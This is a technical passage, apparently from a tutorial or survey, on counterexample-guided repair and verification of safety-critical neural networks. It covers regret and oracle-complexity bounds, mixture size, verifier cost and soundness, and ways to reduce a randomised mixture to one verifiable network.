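A bound that contains ln(m) requires finitely many constraints, but the region X usually contains infinitely many inputs. A grid of inputs solves this if nearby inputs have similar violations. For an aircraft network with five inputs, we can rescale each input to run from 0 to 1 and assume that the violation has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that it changes by at most Lr when no input changes by more than r.

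Dividing each range into 100 cells gives m = 100⁵ = 10¹⁰ boxes. Every input is then within 0.005 of its box's centre in each coordinate. If a mixture's expected violation is at most v at every centre, it is at most v + 0.005L everywhere in X.

For m = 10¹⁰, ln(m) is about 23, so 2 ln(m)/ε² is about 4,600 rounds at ε = 0.1 and 460,000 at ε = 0.01. The sharper analysis of multiplicative weights divides both numbers by four. The grid adds its own error, and keeping that error below 0.01 with 100 cells per input requires L to be at most 2.

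A finer grid adds few rounds but many boxes. With d inputs and a grid error of τ, each input needs about L/(2τ) cells, so ln(m) = d ln(L/(2τ)). Doubling L in the five-input example adds only about 690 rounds at ε = 0.1 but multiplies the number of boxes by 32. Storing 10¹⁰ weights at eight bytes each takes 80 gigabytes. Evaluating a network with 13,300 parameters at every centre takes roughly 2.7 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per round, or about half a minute at 10¹³ operations per second. The method is therefore barely practical for five inputs and impractical for ten.

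The Lipschitz constant must also hold for every network the trainer might return. Multiplying the norms of a network's layers gives a valid constant, but usually far too large a one. An engineer could limit those norms during training, at the risk of excluding good networks.

The same grid can extend a majority vote's guarantee to the whole region. Suppose the trainer uses a stricter test and counts a network as passing at a centre only if its violation there is at most −0.005L. Such a network satisfies the requirement throughout the box around that centre. If there are only two possible answers and more than half the networks pass at every centre, the vote is right at every input in X. With an edge of 0.1 on the stricter test, boosting needs 1,152 rounds.

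### Margins and imperfect oracles

Most of these methods produce ε-feasible models, but a safety requirement usually has to hold exactly. If some model is known to satisfy the requirement with a margin of δ, so that g(u, x) ≤ −δ for every x in X, the engineer can train for the stricter requirement g + δ ≤ 0. A model that violates the stricter requirement by at most δ satisfies the original one exactly. For the aircraft limit of 1,500, this could mean training for 1,490 with a tolerance of 10.

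The usual bound on the number of calls applies, with δ in place of ε. For gradient steps on the model, the bound is (GD/δ)². The first algorithm of Ben-Tal and colleagues returns a 2ε-feasible average, so it needs ε = δ/2 and four times as many calls. With a grid, δ also has to cover the grid error. For a mixture, the margin only makes the expected violation non-positive, so individual networks can still violate the constraints.

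If the margin δ is unknown, the engineer can start with a large guess and halve it whenever the number of counterexamples exceeds the bound for that guess. Exceeding the bound proves that no model has the guessed margin. The first guess that is at most δ is more than δ/2, so that run needs fewer than 4(GD/δ)² counterexamples. The earlier runs add at most a third more, so the total is below 5.4(GD/δ)².

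An additive error of β in the training oracle adds β to a mixture's guarantee, and extra rounds do not reduce this term. In the five-input example, if the target total error is 0.1 and β is 0.05, the regret has to fall to 0.05, which takes about 18,400 rounds instead of 4,600. If β is 0.1 or more, no number of rounds is enough.

The best way to divide the error depends on how much longer training takes when it must be more accurate. If the time for one run grows as 1/β, the total time is proportional to 1/(β(ε − β)²), where ε is now the total error. This is smallest at β = ε/3. If the time for one run grows as 1/β², an even split is best.

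Verifiers introduce numerical errors too. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes new rules that place counterexamples in a separate category if their outputs violate a requirement only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, because different hardware or a different order of operations can change the result. A repair loop with a tolerance near 10⁻⁴ could therefore spend rounds on counterexamples that another computer would not reproduce.

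### How small a mixture can be

Multiplicative weights adds one network to the mixture per round. A better algorithm might need far fewer, but *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms*, by Klein and Young, proves a limit on how few are possible. The limit holds for every algorithm that learns about the available solutions only by asking an oracle, such as a training oracle, for the best one under chosen weights.

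Their result measures error relative to the value of the game. If the best mixture fails with probability at most p at every constraint, an approximate mixture may fail with probability at most (1 + ε)p. The width is ρ = 1/p. For suitable games with m constraints and n networks, the numbers of oracle calls and of networks in the mixture must both be at least of order ρ log(m)/ε², as long as that quantity is below about √m and below n. The bound covers deterministic algorithms and randomised ones that never give a wrong answer.

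The proof uses a random table in which each network fails at each constraint with probability p. Using all the networks equally gives a failure rate close to p at every constraint. If the mixture is restricted to s networks, the number of failures at each constraint is like the number of heads in s tosses of a biased coin. If s is well below ρ log(m)/ε², some of the m constraints will by chance have a failure rate of at least (1 + 5ε)p.

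A small mixture still fails if its networks have unequal weights. There are many bad constraints, and their failures are collectively spread over all s networks. An opponent who picks uniformly among these constraints therefore causes a failure rate above (1 + 3ε)p, whatever the weights. With high probability, this holds for every choice of s networks at once. Each oracle call returns one network, so the lower bound on the mixture's size is also a lower bound on the number of calls.

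This lower bound shows how the number of networks needed grows, but the constant in the proof is tiny. For m = 10¹⁰, p close to 1/2 and ε = 0.1, the bound is less than one network. It also stops growing at about √m, or 100,000 here, so it does not show that the 460,000 rounds at ε = 0.01 are necessary.

A matching upper bound, which Klein and Young credit to Lipton and Young, comes from random sampling. If we draw s networks from the best mixture, however large, the chance that the sample's failure rate at any one constraint exceeds the mixture's by more than ε (now an absolute error) is at most exp(−2sε²). The sum of these chances over m constraints is less than 1 when s exceeds ln(m)/(2ε²), so some sample must avoid this at every constraint. For m = 10¹⁰ and ε = 0.1, 1,152 networks are enough, and 1,400 random draws succeed with more than 99% probability. An engineer can use the same sampling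 to shrink a mixture from a longer run.

A short list of constraints requires fewer networks. Finding the best mixture is a linear program, and it always has an optimal solution that uses at most m networks, where m is the number of constraints on the list. With 20 constraints, 20 networks are enough for an exactly optimal mixture.

The number of networks needed also depends on whether the error is relative or absolute. In the earlier example of 100 networks that each fail at a different input, an equal mixture has a failure rate of 1%. Keeping the rate below 1.5% requires at least 67 networks, since none can have a weight above 0.015. Ten networks are enough if a failure rate of 10% is acceptable.

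### The limit for counterexample methods

Kornowski and Shamir (2024), in *The Oracle Complexity of Simplex-based Matrix Games*, study the learner's side of the problem. They consider an algorithm that looks for a linear classifier with margin γ on a set of data points, each of length at most 1. In each query, the algorithm proposes a weight vector and receives that vector's score on every data point, plus one data point that the algorithm chooses. They call this one-sided access. It reveals more than a counterexample oracle, since two such queries are enough to find the worst data point. Even so, every deterministic algorithm needs on the order of 1/γ² queries in the worst case.

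Their proof constructs the data while the algorithm runs:

1. Whenever the algorithm asks for a new data point, the construction returns a unit vector at right angles to all the data points revealed so far and all the weight vectors proposed so far.
2. Data points that are still hidden always receive a score of zero, so the scores reveal nothing about them.
3. After T queries on T + 1 data points, at least one is still hidden. The construction places it at right angles to the algorithm's final answer, which therefore fails to classify it.

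Yet the sum of the T + 1 data points, rescaled to length 1, is a good classifier. Because the points are at right angles to one another, it scores 1/√(T + 1) on each. The margin is therefore 1/√(T + 1), and T queries were not enough.

The perceptron needs at most 1/γ² updates on such data, so it is essentially optimal. The (GD/ε)² bound for gradient steps on the model rests on the same argument and is also essentially optimal. The construction needs more than about four parameters per query, so for a linear model with 13,300 parameters it covers margins down to about 0.018. Cutting-plane and interior-point methods can go below the limit when accuracy is high relative to the number of parameters, because their counts grow only as log(1/ε), although they also grow polynomially with the size of the problem.

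A similar limit applies to an opponent that can only maximise linear functions over X. Online Frank–Wolfe needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ such maximisations in total to reduce its regret per round to ε. *Sharp Oracle-Regret Tradeoffs for Projection-Free Online Convex Optimization* proves that this is the best possible order when the bound must not depend on the dimension, even for randomised algorithms.

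### Why faster methods need more information

Algorithms for matrix games can use fewer than 1/ε² queries if the queries are two-sided. In a matrix game, a matrix A lists the payoff for each pair of choices. A two-sided query takes a weighting of the rows and a weighting of the columns. It returns each column's average payoff under the row weighting and each row's average payoff under the column weighting. The table below omits constants and logarithms.

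| Access | Best known rate | At ε = 0.01 | At ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 1/ε² | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Two-sided, optimistic Hedge | 1/ε | 100 | 1,000 |
| Two-sided, fastest method | 1/ε^(2/3) | 22 | 100 |

*Solving Matrix Games with Near-Optimal Matvec Complexity* (Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford, 2026) gives the fastest method. It solves a sequence of easier games in which a penalty keeps each player close to a reference strategy. The algorithm still learns something about A from queries that bring it no closer to a solution, which limits how many queries can be wasted. Kornowski and Shamir prove that any deterministic algorithm needs at least order 1/ε^(2/3) queries, up to logarithmic factors. They use a matrix that is a sum of terms, each of which has no effect on the answers to earlier queries, so the algorithm has to uncover the terms one by one.

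A counterexample oracle cannot answer two-sided queries because it returns a single input. In the classifier problem, the second half of a two-sided query is a weighted average of all the data points. Accelerated methods use this average in place of the worst input, giving more weight to inputs with larger violations. The worst input can jump from one side of X to the other after a tiny change in the model, but the average changes gradually, so the algorithm can safely take larger steps. In a repair, computing the average would take a full pass over a grid or a procedure that samples inputs in proportion to their weights, and no ordinary verifier does either.

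Optimistic Hedge has a similar requirement. It adds a forecast to exponential weighting, with each player assuming that the next round's losses will equal the last round's. When both players use it, their strategies change slowly, so the forecasts are nearly right. Their regrets then stay below a bound of order log(mn) however many rounds they play, where m and n are the numbers of choices. A worst-case oracle can change its answer completely from one round to the next, which makes the forecasts useless. For ordinary Hedge with a fixed step size, Syrgkanis and colleagues found a game in which regret against a best-responding opponent grows as √T.

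The learner in such a game also needs the loss of every available choice. If the choices are neural networks, it would have to evaluate every possible network in every round. Karmarkar and colleagues add that even for matrix games, fewer queries do not immediately mean a shorter running time.

*Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (Tsuchiya, 2026) shows that optimistic Hedge is close to the best possible among deterministic methods that average their play. For any pair of deterministic algorithms, there is a game in which the average strategies after T rounds have an error of at least log₂(min(m, n))/(24T), where m and n are the numbers of choices available to the two players and T is at least log₂(min(m, n)). With 10¹⁰ choices on each side, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 therefore takes at least 139 rounds. The bound holds even if each player sees everything the other has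 played and observed.

Tsuchiya also builds the payoff matrix while the algorithms run, adding a term each round that leaves all earlier feedback unchanged and raises the players' combined regret by a fixed amount. After each round, only about half of the choices that still looked equally good can remain so, which means the construction can continue for only about log₂(min(m, n)) rounds. The faster method of Karmarkar and colleagues does not contradict this result because it does not return the average of a no-regret run. Tsuchiya's bound does not cover randomised algorithms.

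### What the calls cost

The annual verification competition gives an idea of how long verification takes now. Its aircraft benchmark has 186 queries, which check φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks and the other six requirements on one network each. According to Ladner and colleagues, the organisers limited each query to 116 seconds so that the whole set fits into six hours. When Katz and colleagues first checked these requirements, verification took between seconds and days, and some queries never finished.

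Larger networks are harder to verify. One 2026 benchmark uses six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, the competition winner, α,β-CROWN, failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 queries (5.0%). On the hardest network, it failed to settle 14.3%.

Starting a verifier also takes time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports startup times of 0.9 to 14.2 seconds, depending on the tool, measured on trivial networks. α,β-CROWN took 6 seconds. A repair program can avoid most of this delay by keeping the verifier loaded between rounds.

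The next table multiplies these times by some of the counts above. The counts of 100 and 10,000 are (GD/ε)² for GD = 1 and ε = 0.1 or 0.01. The other two, from the grid with 10¹⁰ boxes, are numbers of training runs rather than verifier calls, but a training run could easily take as long as a verifier call.

| Calls | 6 seconds each | 116 seconds each | 1,000 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 minutes | 3.2 hours | 28 hours |
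| 4,600 | 7.7 hours | 6.2 days | 53 days |
| 10,000 | 17 hours | 13 days | 116 days |
| 460,000 | 32 days | 1.7 years | 15 years |

More computers can speed up a single oracle call, because a verifier can work on many boxes at once. The rounds still have to run in order, since each depends on the answer to the previous one.

A learner that accepts any counterexample actually needs less computation, because a falsifier can supply most of them. How many it can supply depends on how hard the violations are to find. The competition includes a benchmark with counterexamples planted where projected gradient descent has trouble finding them, and a repair could face the same difficulty in its last few rounds.

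Verifiers also make mistakes. In the 2025 competition, the runner-up, NeuralSAT, settled 2,437 queries but gave five results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 and had no such results. A wrong "no counterexample" result is worse than a small oracle error because it ends the repair with an unsafe network. Checking the final network with a second verifier adds only one call.

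Storage also limits mixtures. At four bytes per parameter, 4,600 aircraft networks take up about 245 megabytes and 460,000 take up about 24 gigabytes. The lookup table these networks were meant to replace was a little over 2 gigabytes. Sampling down to 1,400 networks would reduce storage to about 75 megabytes, if an extra error of 0.1 is acceptable.

### Reusing earlier proofs

Successive networks in a repair are often similar, so a verifier could save time by reusing its previous work. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) does this for an updated network with the same architecture. A verifier that splits a problem into cases produces a tree of splits. The incremental version starts from a modified copy of the old network's tree and prioritizes the kinds of split that worked well on the old network. It still computes new bounds for every case, so it mainly saves time on the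 search for good splits.

*Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) applies a similar idea to repair. Its solver, DeepInc, builds on Marabou and checks whether the old proof still holds for the changed network. The repair method limits how much the weights can change, which makes old proofs more likely to hold. The paper reports that this is quite beneficial when a repair must fix some safety properties while preserving many others.

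Two papers from 2026 show how modest the savings can be, although neither tests repair. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) record combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that the verifier has ruled out, and skip them in later queries. This made Marabou up to 1.9 times faster. The reuse is valid only when the network stays the same and the new query is stricter than the old one. Retraining can make a ruled-out combination possible again, so the records would help only within a single round of repair.

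Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, study templates. A template is a box of values at some intermediate layer from which the verifier has already proved that the rest of the network behaves correctly. If a new query's values at that layer fall inside the box, the verifier can stop there. In their model of the running time, the speedup is

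1 / (1 + c − q(K − k)/K),

where K is the number of layers, k is the template's layer, q is the share of queries that fall inside a template, and c is the relative cost of making and checking templates. With seven layers, a template at layer 2 and c = 0.05, the verifier runs about 1.6 times faster if 60% of queries match, but slightly slower than without templates if only 5% do.

Das and colleagues found that match rates vary widely with the network and its training. Their tool predicts whether templates will help and where to put them, and was on average 1.13 times faster than an earlier template method. A template depends only on the layers after it, so it should stay valid after a repair that changes only earlier layers.

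Even if each oracle call reliably took half as long, the engineer could reduce ε by only about 30% in the same total time, because the number of calls grows as 1/ε².

### Why real repairs need fewer rounds

When Boetius and colleagues repaired 34 aircraft networks, every run finished within three hours. That is enough time for about 100 rounds if each round of training and verification takes 100 seconds. The small examples in earlier sections also finished well below their bounds. The one-parameter repair used 99 counterexamples, compared with a bound of 10,000, and the majority vote took three rounds of boosting, compared with a bound of 20.

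One reason for the difference is that the bounds assume the worst value of every quantity at once. The (GD/ε)² bound assumes that the learner starts as far as possible from a feasible model, that gradients are always as steep as possible, and that every violation is barely above ε. A repair usually starts from a network that already works on most inputs, and its first counterexamples may have large violations. Retraining on the whole list also changes the network more than a single gradient step does.

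The lower bounds rely on problems in which each answer gives almost no information about the rest. In Kornowski and Shamir's construction, every data point is orthogonal to all the others, so learning one does not help with the next. In a real network, neighbouring inputs share most of their active neurons, so fixing one counterexample often fixes the inputs around it. A few well-chosen counterexamples can therefore replace a large part of the grid.

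The random tables in Klein and Young's proof require large mixtures because the networks fail independently. Real networks often fail together, as in the ensemble of three where a single perturbation could fool every member. Mixing then achieves little, so a small mixture may be nearly as good as the best one.

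## Getting back to one network that can be verified

Even a small mixture is awkward to deploy, because a verifier needs a fixed function to check. There are four ways to simplify a mixture.

| Method | What it preserves | What remains to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Drop most networks with a linear program | Expected violation at the listed constraints | Every unlisted input |
| Replace the random draw with a fixed function of the input | Failure rates averaged over many inputs | Every individual input |
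| Train one new network to copy the mixture | Nothing for certain | The whole region |
| Join the members into one large network | The guarantee for the output average or vote | Unlisted inputs, on a much larger network |

### Shrinking the mixture

The best mixture for m listed constraints needs at most m networks. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, also take the performance loss J into account, which raises the limit to m + 1. Given T trained networks, they choose probabilities p₁, …, p_T that

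minimise Σ pₜJ(θₜ) subject to Σ pₜgᵢ(θₜ) ≤ ε for every constraint i,

where the probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1. This is a linear program, so some corner of the allowed set is optimal. At a corner in T dimensions, at least T of the constraints on p hold with equality. One of them makes the probabilities add up to 1, and at most m are limits on the violation. The remaining T − m − 1 or more must have the form pₜ = 0, which leaves at most m + 1 networks. Violation limits that aren't reached don't count, so the number is often smaller.

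If J is 1 for model A and 0 for model B in the three-input game, the program should use A as little as possible. Input x₂ requires A's probability to be at least 1/3, and the other two inputs allow it to be up to 1/2. The solution therefore gives A a probability of 1/3, with one tight constraint and two networks in the mixture.

Cotter and colleagues tried this on the corrupted digits from Chen and colleagues' experiment. They saved 100 networks during one training run, and the program put all the weight on one of them. Its test error was 1.62% to 1.67% on the four corruptions, compared with 1.96% to 2.15% for a network drawn uniformly from all 100. Much of that improvement may come from discarding early, half-trained networks. The chosen network was only slightly better than the last network from ordinary training on all four corruptions, which had errors of 1.75% to 1.92%. The chosen network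 had almost no training error on any corruption, so a mixture could hardly improve on it.

A second experiment, on income prediction with four fairness constraints, reduced 100 linear models to three. The mixture met its 95% targets on the training data, but two of the ratios fell to 94.4% and 94.9% on test data. This weakness is predictable, because the program uses up any slack in the constraints to improve J and so leaves no margin for inputs outside the list. An engineer repairing a network should therefore tighten the listed constraints before solving the program.

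### Making the draw a function of the input

A computer can imitate a random draw by hashing the input, which scrambles its digits into a random-looking number, and using that number to pick a network. The same input then always gets the same network. In *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (2019), Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta proved that hashing approximately preserves rates over large groups of inputs, such as the share of applicants a classifier accepts, as long as no single input makes up much of the group.

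This guarantee doesn't help because a safety requirement applies to each input individually. If the mixture fails with probability 1% at some input, the hashed version fails there either always or never. Over the whole region, the hashed version fails on roughly 1% of inputs, so a verifier would reject it.

A majority vote is better than hashing for repair, though it does worse by Cotter and colleagues' measure. They object to voting because it distorts overall rates. On a law school dataset, for example, it changed the training objective by 0.118, compared with 0.004 for hashing. In a repair, the distortion is useful because it removes failures. Suppose there are two possible answers and the mixture is wrong 40% of the time at every input. The vote is then right everywhere, while the hashed classifier is wrong on about 40% of inputs.

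An attacker who knows the hash function can try small variations of an input offline until one selects a network that fails. At a failure rate of 1%, this takes about 100 attempts on average, and the successful input then works every time. A secret hash prevents the offline search, but the attacker can still submit the variations to the live system. Cotter and colleagues describe a spammer who sends many copies of a message that differ only in spacing. They suggest grouping similar inputs so that all inputs in a group share a hash value. Larger groups give better protection but preserve the overall rates less accurately.

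Results for average error have the same limitation. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) makes a randomised classifier deterministic without weakening its error guarantee, but only for certain input distributions. When the inputs are strings of d values of ±1, d must be at least log₂(2 ln(2/δ)/ε²). For an error of ε = 0.01 and a failure probability of δ = 0.05, this means at least 17 dimensions. With fewer dimensions, individual inputs are presumably too probable.

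For a repair, a lookup table would be better than a hash. The engineer could divide the region into boxes and record for each one a network that a verifier has proved safe throughout that box. Every network may fail somewhere, as long as each box has at least one that is safe throughout it. For an aircraft network, 20 divisions per input give 3.2 million boxes, and one byte per box is enough to choose among 256 networks. At one second per proof, verification would take at least 37 days on one machine, but the proofs are independent and can run in parallel. The system is deterministic and provably safe, although its advisories may change abruptly at the edges of boxes.

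### Distilling the mixture

Distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the mixture's outputs. The regret bounds don't apply to the student. A student with the same architecture as the members can't do better than the pure value, so it loses any advantage the mixture had over the best single network. To keep that advantage, the student has to be larger or have a different design.

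A student trained with squared error on the outputs of randomly drawn members approaches the average of those outputs, which can violate a non-convex requirement such as φ3 even when every member satisfies it. The student should therefore copy the vote or another target that satisfies the requirement.

A student that closely agrees with the mixture on sampled inputs may still be unsafe on the inputs between them, but the mixture can help repair it. When the verifier finds a counterexample, the mixture's vote can supply a suitable output for that input, as the expert does in DAgger, and the engineer can check that output against the requirement before training the student on it. If this loop stops, the guarantee comes entirely from the verifier's proof about the student.

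### Verifying the combined network

Averaging the networks' outputs needs no distillation, because the result is already a single network with one extra layer. Five aircraft networks combined this way have 1,500 ReLU units instead of 300. In the worst case, a verifier has to check every combination of active and inactive units, so the number of cases could rise from 2³⁰⁰ to 2¹⁵⁰⁰.

When the set of safe outputs is convex, proving each member safe separately is enough to prove the mixture safe. The combined proof is necessary when some members fail, which is also when a mixture is most useful.

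Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022) measured the difficulty in *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, using digit classifiers with 30 hidden ReLU units each. They used the verifier Marabou to check whether an ensemble of five could misclassify a slightly altered image. Although the ensemble had only 150 hidden units, 35% of these queries were still unfinished after 24 hours. Checking whether one alteration could make two particular members both misclassify the image usually took a few seconds, and only about 1% of these pairwise queries timed out.

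The pairwise queries can also help choose better ensembles. Each network gets a uniqueness score, which is 1 minus the average share of test regions where it and another member can fail on the same input. Replacing a low-scoring member with a higher-scoring network made the ensemble significantly more robust on 200 random test images and changed its ordinary accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Replacing a high-scoring member with a worse one made the ensemble less robust.

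In 108,000 pairwise queries on digits and clothing images, verification found 49,978 shared failures, while the strongest gradient attack found 27,703. An engineer who relied on attacks alone would overestimate an ensemble's diversity.

Pairwise queries can also certify a vote, though Amir and colleagues didn't use them this way. If exactly one answer is right, a vote among three networks can fail only when two of them fail at the same input. Proving that none of the three pairs shares a failure therefore certifies the vote, and each proof involves only two networks. The same test works for larger ensembles, but it is stricter than necessary because a vote of five can be right even when two networks fail. Nearly half of the pairwise queries in their experiments found a shared failure, so many of these ensembles would not have passed.

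### When one network is enough

Finding a single robust model is NP-hard in general, but rich classes of networks may still contain one that is almost as good as the best mixture. Suppose the violation is convex in the network's outputs and changes by at most M per unit of output. The output average of the best mixture then has a violation of at most the mixed value w at every input. If some single network stays within ν of this average everywhere, its violation is at most w + Mν, so the pure value v satisfies

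v ≤ w + Mν.

The neuron that outputs max(0, θx) shows that the bound can be exact. The output average of its best mixture is 1/2 at both x = 1 and x = −1, while any single neuron outputs zero at one of these inputs, so ν = 1/2. With M = 1 and w = 1/2, the bound is 1, which is the pure value. A network with two such neurons can output |x| and satisfy the requirement at both inputs. (A wide enough network can always represent the output average exactly, so the single network may need to be as large as the ensemble it replaces.)

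Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, use a similar bound for problems with a performance loss J and m constraints on averages over the data. The opponent gives each constraint i a non-negative weight λᵢ, called a multiplier, and the trainer minimises J(θ) + Σ λᵢℓᵢ(θ), where ℓᵢ is the average violation of constraint i. Let P be the smallest J for a single network that meets the constraints. Let D be the trainer's minimum under the opponent's best multipliers. Under mild conditions, D is also the smallest expected J for a mixture that meets the constraints in expectation. The duality gap P − D is therefore the price of insisting on one network, and it satisfies

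P − D ≤ Mν(1 + ‖λ̃‖₁).

Here λ̃ holds the best multipliers when every constraint is tightened by Mν, and ν measures how closely a network can match any function in a convex class that contains all the networks. The proof starts with the best mixture for the tightened problem, whose J is at most Mν‖λ̃‖₁ above D. The average of the mixture's outputs does at least as well, because J and the constraints are convex in the outputs. Replacing that average with a single network within ν of it adds at most Mν to J and to each constraint, so the network still meets the original constraints. *The empirical duality gap of constrained statistical learning* (2020) adds an error term of order √(log N / N) for using N training examples instead of exact averages.

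A small gap means that a good single network exists, but training may still return a bad one. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) gets a deterministic classifier by fixing the multipliers at their averages over the whole run and training once more. The resulting classifier may violate the constraints slightly. This method would do much worse on the single neuron. The average weights there are equal, so the trainer returns θ = 1 or θ = −1, and either one fails completely at one input.

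Elenter and colleagues bound this error too. The constraint values of any network that is optimal for the best multipliers λ differ from those of the ideal solution by at most

M[1 + κ₀κ₁(1 + Δ)] · √(2mMν(1 + ‖λ‖₁)/μ₀).

The constant μ₀ measures how strongly J curves in the outputs, and κ₀ compares the largest curvature with μ₀. The constant κ₁ is large when the constraints are nearly redundant, and Δ bounds the sum of the multipliers. With one constraint and every constant except ν equal to 1, the bound is 6√ν. Limiting the error to 0.01 then requires ν to be below 0.000003, while ν = 0.005 is enough for a duality gap of 0.01.

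The theorem assumes that J and the constraints are convex and smooth in the outputs, that J is strongly convex, that some function satisfies every constraint by a margin, and that the constraints' gradients are linearly independent at the solution. The last assumption fits repair poorly, because many neighbouring inputs impose nearly the same constraint.

A more serious problem is that ν measures root-mean-square error. A network that is wrong by 10 on 0.01% of inputs and exact elsewhere has a root-mean-square error of only 0.1. Near-zero duality gaps are therefore good evidence that one network can meet average constraints, but little evidence of how it performs on the worst input.

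### Oscillation and the last network

Even with average constraints, the engineer has to decide when to stop training. In a fairness experiment by Elenter and colleagues, at least one constraint was violated in 85% of the iterations shown, and most constraints were violated 30% to 45% of the time. But the violations were small, and the last network did about as well as one drawn at random from the run. The largest violations shrank by up to a factor of ten as the model became richer.

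The requirement xθ ≤ 0 shows why the last model can be poor. If the learner and the opponent take gradient steps at the same time, θ becomes θ − ηx and x becomes x + ηθ, so θ² + x² grows by a factor of 1 + η² in every round. The pair (θ, x) spirals away from the solution at zero until it reaches the edge of the allowed set, even though its average over the run approaches the solution.

The same problem arises in training language models to be helpful subject to a limit on average harm. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, report that alternating updates of the model and the multipliers often fail to converge. Their method retrains the model nearly to completion after each change in the multipliers. They prove that this method finds the best constrained model, up to a gap that depends on what the network can represent. *Provably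 Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) also bounds the constraint violation, but leaves models defined by a network's parameters to future work.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) reduces the oscillation with optimism, the forecasting idea behind optimistic Hedge. Their implementation updates the multiplier with 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁ instead of the current gradient gₜ, which anticipates the model's next move. They prove that if the policy can be any distribution over answers, the distance from the last policy to the optimum shrinks by a constant factor each round. For a network, the last policy is only guaranteed to get within some distance of the optimum, which depends on the accuracy of the updates and on the smallest probability the model gives to any answer. This probability is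 tiny for long answers, so the theorem may guarantee very little in practice.

They tested the method on a model with 7 billion parameters, using step sizes deliberately large enough to make the standard method unstable. The optimistic version met its safety constraint and scored higher than the standard method on both helpfulness and safety. This is good evidence that optimism stabilises training, but a constraint on the average score still allows unsafe answers to some prompts.

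### Errors in the verifier

For a single network, the guarantee depends on the verifier. An engineer can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false claim that none exists is much harder to detect. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark. The organisers later found that these results were unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

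Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, test for such errors by training networks to fail at chosen inputs while resisting ordinary attacks everywhere else. The verifiers' initial attack misses these counterexamples, so the verifiers have to attempt a proof. They found bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT using 206 counterexamples hidden in 26 networks.

In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach and build networks that are safe by construction. One design begins with layers that map the entire input region to a single point, so the output can't change however complicated the later layers are. Their tests revealed several problems with numerical tolerances and a bug in popular verifiers. They also note that the competition settles some disagreements between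 verifiers by majority vote, which could favour an error that several tools share.

A repair stops at the first proof, even a false one, so the risk of ending with an unsafe network grows over the rounds. If a verifier wrongly approves 0.1% of the unsafe networks it checks, a repair that submits 100 of them has almost a 10% chance of ending with one. A final check with a second verifier helps most if the two tools share no code. Training with a margin larger than the verifier's numerical tolerance protects against rounding errors but not against bugs.

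### A failure rate or a proof

Given these errors, one could argue for accepting a mixture with a known failure rate. Its random draw is independent of the situation, so a 1% bound holds even in the worst encounter, provided that nobody can see the draw or retry until the mixture fails. A deterministic network that fails in 1% of tests could fail every time in one kind of encounter. Engineers can also combine a failure rate with the rates of independent safeguards. For models too large to verify, no proof is available anyway.

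The case for a single verified network is partly practical. Cotter and colleagues note that randomised classifiers are hard to test and debug, and after an accident an investigator would want to reproduce what the system did. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which covers models that stay frozen after approval, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to verify the trained model's stability across its operating conditions. That would be difficult for a hashed mixture, because a tiny change in the input can select a different network.

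A mixture also can't reach a very low failure rate unless it has very many members or one of them is safe everywhere. If all N members fail somewhere, the worst failure rate is at least 1/N, because some member is chosen with at least that probability. Keeping the rate to one in a million at every input would then take at least a million aircraft networks, or about 53 gigabytes. If one member is safe everywhere, the engineer can deploy that network alone.
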